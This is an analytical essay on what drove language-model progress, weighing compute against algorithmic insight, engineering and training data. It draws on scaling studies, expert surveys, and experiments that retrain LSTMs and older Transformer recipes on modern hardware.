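Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that all developers are equally good. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Their formula is

log-odds of a right answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

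The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that scored 30% would be expected to score about 49% with ten times the compute. The period term is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it captures progress shared by the whole field. The developer term captures what one company does better than others. The remainder is specific to a single model.

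Any of these terms converts into a compute-equivalent gain. For models released from mid-2024 onwards, the period term is 0.69 higher than for those released before October 2023, so the shared gain is

10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5.

The gains for individual developers, measured against small developers, range from 2.3 for the Chinese company DeepSeek to about 60 for Microsoft. Even within one company, after adjusting for date and compute, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

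Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, while company-specific effects explain 14–18% of differences overall (and up to 34% in some groups of models). These percentages measure different things, and compute's share depends on which models are compared and how. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and the largest share, 47%, is unexplained. The frontier figure comes from the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. It accounts for 116% of the improvement between them (2.9 units of log-odds, against a total improvement of 2.5), because GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient for a model from its developer.

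The compute figures for some of the most important models, including GPT-4.5, are third-party estimates. Removing the models with such estimates left the main pattern in place.

These results may not apply to 2017–2020. By October 2022, practically every developer used a Transformer, had seen GPT-3 and could read the Chinchilla paper. An input that every developer has can't explain differences between their models, even if it is necessary. In 2018, this knowledge was still unevenly spread or didn't exist, so it could have mattered far more. GPT-4.5 also used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, a gap so large that compute would dominate almost any comparison.

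### What the "algorithms" term contains

In these formulas, algorithmic progress is a residual. It includes every improvement in performance that didn't come from adding parameters, tokens or arithmetic, whether the source was a new network design or cleaner text. Ho and colleagues say that they can't tell whether later models needed less text because their methods used it better or because the text itself was better. This is a serious limitation, since nearly all the gain they measured came from needing less text. They also estimate that later models' ability to read longer passages at once may have lowered the loss by 10–60% as much as everything they call algorithmic progress.

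A student model that learns from a larger model's output looks very efficient because the teacher's compute isn't counted. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities while using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models, good data sets and engineering excellence as possible ingredients of the "secret sauce", so their developer term also combines several factors.

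In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes tries to take one residual apart. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Nanochat, a small open project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. He suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
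| Better training text | 8 |

Without the hardware, the residual is 100-fold. On a logarithmic scale, learning methods (mostly insight) make up 35% of it, software (mostly engineering) 20% and text 45%. But Byrnes chose factors that seemed plausible and multiplied to 600. Swapping the factors for methods and software would fit the total equally well, and the estimate would then favor engineering over insight.

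Much of the engineering doesn't appear in the residual because the formulas count it as compute. If two laboratories in 2019 had identical clusters, but one got 20% of peak speed from its chips and the other 40%, the second would perform twice as many operations in the same three months and train a better model. The formula would attribute the improvement to compute, although the difference was entirely in the software. Similarly, a laboratory that can rescue a run after the loss jumps publishes a large model, while one that can't publishes nothing and is missing from the data.

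The formulas also count the effect of conviction as compute. OpenAI chose to use roughly 300 times as much compute on GPT-3 as on GPT-2, and the resulting improvement counts as an effect of compute. A company that had the chips but didn't believe in the project built no model and is therefore missing from the data. So even if a study finds that compute explains 90% of an improvement, the scarce factor could have been compute, engineering or conviction.

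The residual also depends on compute. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that better methods come from extensive trial and error on computers, so algorithmic progress is "just 'compute' in a trenchcoat". That goes too far for ideas that took little compute to test, but it fairly describes the Chinchilla rule, which took more than 400 training runs to establish. So even if we measured the residual perfectly, we could not tell from it whether insight or engineering had held language models back.

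### Asking researchers

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked machine learning researchers to consider a past with less of one input, and then asked, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" Between June and August 2022, the survey reached about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2021. Of these, 738 (17%) replied, and each question went to a random subset of them.

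| Imagined change | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort over the past decade | 25% less progress |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much effort on enlarging training data sets and making them available | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |

The answers add up to 220%, so they are not shares of a whole. The questions resemble the test for a binding constraint, which also changes one input at a time, but they don't specify that the other inputs stay fixed. A respondent who imagines half the funding may well imagine fewer researchers and smaller computers too.

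The changes also differ in size. Computing becomes four times as expensive as it really was, while researcher effort falls only by half, so hardware would probably look more important even if the two mattered equally. The question about algorithms comes closest to method insight, since its suggested scenario is "conceptual insights being half as frequent". Respondents thought this would reduce progress by twice as much as halving researcher effort would. The two answers are consistent if half as many researchers would still have found most of the important ideas.

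Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the questions in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, though again each question went to only some respondents. Cheaper computing again ranked as the most important input. Researcher effort and algorithms ranked as the least important, whereas a year earlier algorithms had tied for second place. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between may have made scale look more decisive, but the sample had also changed. The answers for the five inputs were fairly close together, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. They also suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because so many answers were exactly 0% or 100%.

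Both surveys were about AI in general, and both came after GPT-3, so hindsight could have shaped the answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey published a month before GPT-2, shows what some experts believed beforehand. In it, 51.2% of participants said that unlimited computing resources would at least double the pace of AI research. The rest, who expected a smaller effect, would have had little reason to support a very expensive training run.

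None of the questions separates insight from engineering. "Researcher effort" covers both inventing a network design and keeping a thousand chips working. Most respondents had also published research papers, and few of them can have trained a model of GPT-3's size, so they had much more experience of the search for new methods than of the problems of large training runs.

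## Experiments that retrain old methods

Statistical studies of published models can't separate the effects of better network designs from those of cleaner text, because both changed over the same years. Experimenters can separate them by training models with the old methods on today's computers and changing one thing at a time. These experiments also test the weakest premise of the overhang argument, because they show how much more compute a model like GPT-2 would have needed without the Transformer.

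### Three networks on the same text

Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM, an early-style Transformer and a modern Transformer on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The LSTMs followed a recipe considered strong in 2017 and had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, while the Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million. Every model used the same tokens and optimizer, AdamW, and trained on 40 tokens per parameter. The team tuned the learning rate for each design at eleven sizes. The largest run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

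They also changed one part at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. That loss is equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| A newer curve for bending numbers between matrix multiplications (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Marking each token's position by rotation instead of by fixed waves | 1.44 |
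| Rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A different schedule for lowering the learning rate | less than 1.05 |
| AdamW instead of the simpler update rule SGD | 1.67 |

The early-style Transformer undoes four of these improvements at once, keeping only AdamW. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the team measured 1.33 times. They explain that swapping one part at a time exaggerates each part's value, just as a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Going from the LSTM to the modern Transformer made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplication.

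So at this scale everything they tested, including the Transformer, comes to less than a factor of ten. The exact numbers depend on the method. Single training curves give 2.7 and 5.9, while the fitted curves give 1.33 and 7.9.

### A gain that grows with the size of the run

The gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer widened as the models improved, from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues took 1.9 nats as the loss that no model can beat on this text and fitted a curve to the rest. With C for compute in FLOP, they found

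early-style Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^−0.089

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067.

The modern Transformer's exponent, −0.093, is close to the early one's, so the small improvements help about equally at every size. The LSTM's curve is flatter, so if a developer gives a Transformer ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.089 ÷ 0.067) ≈ 21 times as much to keep up, and its compute disadvantage roughly doubles.

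Extended to the budgets that notable models had in 2017, the curves put the Transformer's gain at about 77. Ho and colleagues had estimated 7.2 from published results, with a formula that gave every design the same exponents. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a gain of 77 is worth

log 77 ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 3.1 years.

Without the Transformer, developers using LSTMs would have needed about three more years of compute growth to reach the loss that a Transformer could reach in 2017. The small improvements between the early Transformer and the modern one are equivalent to about ten weeks of compute growth.

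The team divided the gains among their sources for 2023 compute budgets of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They calculated the effect of the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules from DeepMind's published formula instead of training models to test it.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Worth in years of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 4.2 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.9 |
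| Small improvements, including networks that use only some parameters per token | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Total | 3,360 | 5.8 |

The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues extrapolated, but most of the apparent yearly progress may come from one invention that helped more as compute grew. Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If everyone had switched to Transformers in 2018 and made no other change to their methods until 2025, a comparison with LSTMs would still have shown methods improving every year. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from a decade of better methods at perhaps 20-fold at a constant 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from cheaper hardware over the same time.

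### How far to trust the curves

The 2017 figure requires extending the curves only about tenfold beyond the largest run, but the 2023 figure requires extending them about 65,000-fold. When the team widened or narrowed the difference between the exponents by a quarter, keeping the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The total in an earlier version of the paper was 6,930, twice the current one.

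The LSTM's exponent is less certain than the Transformer's, which agrees with larger studies. The team found very little published work on how LSTMs scale, and they admit that an exhaustive search for good settings might improve the LSTM's curve. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers properly, and nobody has put the same effort into LSTMs. However, the team did use later knowledge to improve its LSTMs. The 2017 recipe included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it memorising a small collection of text. Dropout does harm when there is plenty of web text, and removing it lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

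The passages were also short, at 128 tokens. LSTMs perform about as well as Transformers early in a passage but worse later on, so longer passages would probably have widened the gap.

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) provides some independent support from speech recognition. It found an exponent of −0.197 for Transformers and −0.167 for LSTMs on recorded speech. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the trends implied that the Transformer would overtake it. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The size of that advantage at GPT-3's scale is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

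### Whether recurrent networks would have worked

An LSTM is a kind of recurrent neural network (RNN). In 2020 Gwern wrote that "Even RNNs probably would've worked" in place of the Transformer, whose advantage seemed to be mostly efficiency. Gwern added that large RNNs cost much more to train and are much harder to spread over several machines.

In this experiment, the loss of an LSTM also kept falling as compute grew, at least in the range tested. Based on the fitted curves, an LSTM would need roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP to match an early-style Transformer trained with 10²¹ FLOP, Dynomight's figure for GPT-2. That is about 600 times as much compute. At its Linpack speed, BlueGene/L would have taken 68 years to train the LSTM and 41 days to train the Transformer. Titan, the fastest computer of 2012, would have taken about thirteen months to train the LSTM. If the difference between the exponents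 is off by a quarter, the factor of 600 could be as low as about 150 or as high as about 3,000. Even at 150, BlueGene/L would have needed 17 years.

The same curves imply that older methods would have needed about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match GPT-3, some 4,000 times what OpenAI used. At the price Cottier estimated for GPT-3's final run, that would have cost about $48 billion instead of $12 million. Very few organisations could have spent that much in 2020, and none had a good reason to.

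These figures count only arithmetic, so they understate the LSTM's disadvantage. An LSTM must process tokens one at a time, while a Transformer in training processes every token of a passage at once, in a few large matrix multiplications. Graphics processors are built for such multiplications and would sit idle for much of an LSTM's training. Gwern's claim is therefore right in principle, but the efficiency he treats as secondary determined whether training the model was feasible. For 2005, the overhang argument fails without the Transformer or something equally good. For 2012, whether it holds without one is a close call, and only for a model of GPT-2's quality.

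Recurrent networks as a family compare better with Transformers than the old LSTM does. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned recurrent network that can process a whole passage in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP for a single run. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude. Its method of combining tokens takes less arithmetic than the Transformer's, so the same amount of compute can train a larger network.

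Some of the team work at NXAI, the company that develops the xLSTM, and their main experiment used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which a Transformer needs a lot of compute to compare tokens with one another. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that only a Transformer could have scaled. It doesn't show that the recurrent networks of 2016 would have scaled, because the xLSTM depends on changes that nobody had made then. The field still lacked an insight about method, though more than one insight could have worked.

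### Old and new recipes with old and new text

Gundlach and colleagues used the same text throughout, so their experiment can't show how much better text improves a model. Beren, a blogger with experience in the field, argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Beren cited Qwen3, a Chinese model that has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but gets much better results. Beren proposed testing an old and a new training recipe, each with both old and new text, and predicted that most of the gain would come from the text.

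An experiment published in September 2026 did almost exactly this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published model recipe (the network design, update rule and settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest was UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a far larger scrape of the web.

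The researchers trained models with different combinations of recipe and text at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the model's size to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, because some collections of text are easier to predict than others and so the models' losses weren't comparable. The compute-equivalent gain is the reduction in compute needed to reach the same test score.

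At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the change in recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. At the rate compute for notable models has grown, these gains equal about 21 and 11 months of growth. The 2019 collection was large enough for these runs, since Chinchilla's rule calls for only about 6 billion tokens at the top budget. The gain from newer text must therefore have come mainly from the kind of text rather than the amount.

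The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and one for the text explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap. Multiplying them predicts a 44-fold joint gain, but the researchers measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Separate measurements of the Transformer's parts also add up to more than their combined effect.

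The choice of tests greatly affects how training texts compare. The Pile, a later collection that mixes web pages with research papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, did much worse than OpenWebText. The researchers attribute this to the tests, which consist of ordinary English prose and barely measure knowledge of patents. This makes it hard to judge Amodei's belief that variety was what GPT-2's text had and GPT-1's lacked, because a varied collection may teach a model many things that a narrow test misses. Beren compares modern training text to obsessive coaching for an exam, which greatly improves a pupil's score. Some of the factor of 12.0 probably reflects training text that resembles the test questions.

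### Whether better text is insight or engineering

The Reddit filter used to collect GPT-2's training text can be described in one sentence, and outsiders rebuilt the collection from its description, so the filter counts as an insight by the rule used for training fixes. Later collections are harder to copy from a description. Building one requires extracting readable text from billions of badly formatted pages, removing duplicates, training a classifier, and then training small models on each version to see which works best. The idea of using a classifier is simple, and most of the work is testing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has remarked that many past improvements in training text seem like ones an automated researcher could have found by trial and error. Such work looks more like engineering than invention, although a rival can skip it once someone releases the finished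 collection.

Better filtering may also matter less for large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested filters with plentiful compute and scarce text, and found that the unfiltered collection eventually gave the best result. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), which studied models that learn from images and captions, found that keeping only the top 10–20% of examples worked best for short training. With twenty times as much training, the ranking reversed, because the model had seen the same good examples too many times.

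OpenAI, however, had more filtered text than it used to train GPT-3, so strict filtering did little harm. The early developers were probably right to filter strictly, but a factor measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, may not hold for models of GPT-3's size.

### Where the two experiments agree

In both experiments, refinements to the Transformer saved little compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that four well-known changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.33. In the 2026 experiment, everything that changed between GPT-2's recipe and OLMo-2's reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Both factors are smaller than a year's growth in computing. Byrnes had guessed at a similar pattern when he broke down the falling cost of matching GPT-2.

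The totals, 3,360 and about 15, are not comparable:

| | Gundlach and colleagues | The 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest method | LSTM | GPT-2's Transformer |
| Text | The same throughout | Changes each year |
| Measure of success | Loss on web text | Score on ten tests |
| Budget for the headline figure | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, by extrapolation | 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The larger total includes the switch to the Transformer, which the 2026 experiment leaves out because its oldest recipe already uses one. The smaller total includes better training text, which may help with test questions without lowering the loss on ordinary web pages. In reply to a discussion of Beren's post, a coauthor of the Gundlach paper said that many specific changes had led to many specific differences in what models can do, and that it was hard to count them in the same units.

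One of the small improvements, using only some of a network's parameters for each token, may be larger than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a constant factor of 2, taken from earlier literature. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research group Forethought, cites two studies that found larger gains. The factor is 7 at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The gain grows with the compute budget in both, but the estimates of its size differ widely.

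The paper on the 2026 experiment warns against concluding that research on models was unimportant, and argues that its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. As networks, passages and clusters grow, gradients explode and memory runs out, and much research on models went into raising the scale at which these problems occur. QK norm, the rescaling step that rescued Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, is part of OLMo-2's recipe, but it gives almost no benefit to a small model that would have trained smoothly anyway. Gundlach and colleagues similarly say that several of the changes they tested save little arithmetic but make training more reliable.

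Both experiments measure how much compute a successful run needs, so they don't count the benefit of engineering techniques that turn a failed run into a successful one. Neither total would include the months that Meta and Tsinghua spent trying to stabilize training.

### How much computing the ideas themselves needed

If a method's advantage grows with the size of the run, researchers with small computers may not notice it. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limited compute therefore makes it harder to discover better methods as well as to use them. Some methods might do worse than their rivals at small sizes and better at large ones, as the Transformer did in speech.

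The Chinchilla rule fits this argument very well. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived gives the factor by which a developer would overspend by following Kaplan's rule:

| Compute (FLOP) | Overspending under Kaplan's rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

No experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP could have revealed the mistake through lost efficiency. Byrnes suggests that this is partly why the correction took until 2022, since the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and researchers found it fairly soon after that.

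The argument is weaker for the Transformer. On text, a tiny Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP already matched an LSTM trained with 7.9 times as much compute. At peak speed, one node of BlueGene/L, roughly what a graduate student had in 2005, could have finished the Transformer run in two days and the LSTM run in about seventeen. Someone who thought of the Transformer in 2005 could therefore have seen that it was better, given patience and good settings. But researchers usually try dozens of variants before settling on a design, and seventeen days is a long time to wait for each comparison.

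Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing went into 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. The models in the original Transformer paper took a total of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one server with eight graphics processors. OpenAI's estimate for the same paper was about a fifth of that. The server gave a research team in 2017 nearly a quarter of the peak speed of BlueGene/L, the fastest supercomputer of 2005.

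Barnett's other estimates differ widely by type of innovation:

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of cutting text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| The Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| A simpler way of rescaling numbers (RMSNorm) | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Nvidia's method of splitting layers across chips | 2019 | 7 × 10²² |
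| The Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ |

The early network designs took little compute to develop, but finding out how models scale took a lot. The Chinchilla work used a third as much compute as GPT-3. A small laboratory could have invented the Transformer but not established how it scales. Some advances in running large clusters needed little computation but many chips. Testing Microsoft's ZeRO, for example, took only a few training steps, but they had to run on hundreds of processors.

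Barnett concludes that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if regulators had limited researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, which seems to count against the dependence on compute. However, that limit was high by earlier standards, since BlueGene/L would have needed 41 days to provide that much compute. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and the earlier work each innovation built on, so they understate how much compute researchers used. They may still overstate how much was necessary, because researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. The compute used to develop new innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper.

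Gwern retells a story from Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, who heard a talk on neural networks as a graduate student in about 1981 and built one with his fellow students. The network solved a couple of toy problems, but on the first real one it ran overnight and then for another day without settling on an answer, so they gave up and went back to programming knowledge by hand. Gwern estimates that a 2020 graphics processor would do all that arithmetic in under a thousandth of a second. The students had the idea but drew the wrong conclusion about it because their computer was too slow.

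The type of computer matters as well as its speed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at large matrix multiplications, and the field took neural networks seriously only after people began to train them on graphics processors, which were designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

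The Transformer probably won this kind of lottery too. Most of its computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do best, while the LSTM reads step by step and uses them inefficiently. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a rejected idea would have succeeded on other hardware, and the xLSTM is a rare case where researchers went back to find out. Beck and colleagues compared it with the Transformer in 672 runs, which used 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in total, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.
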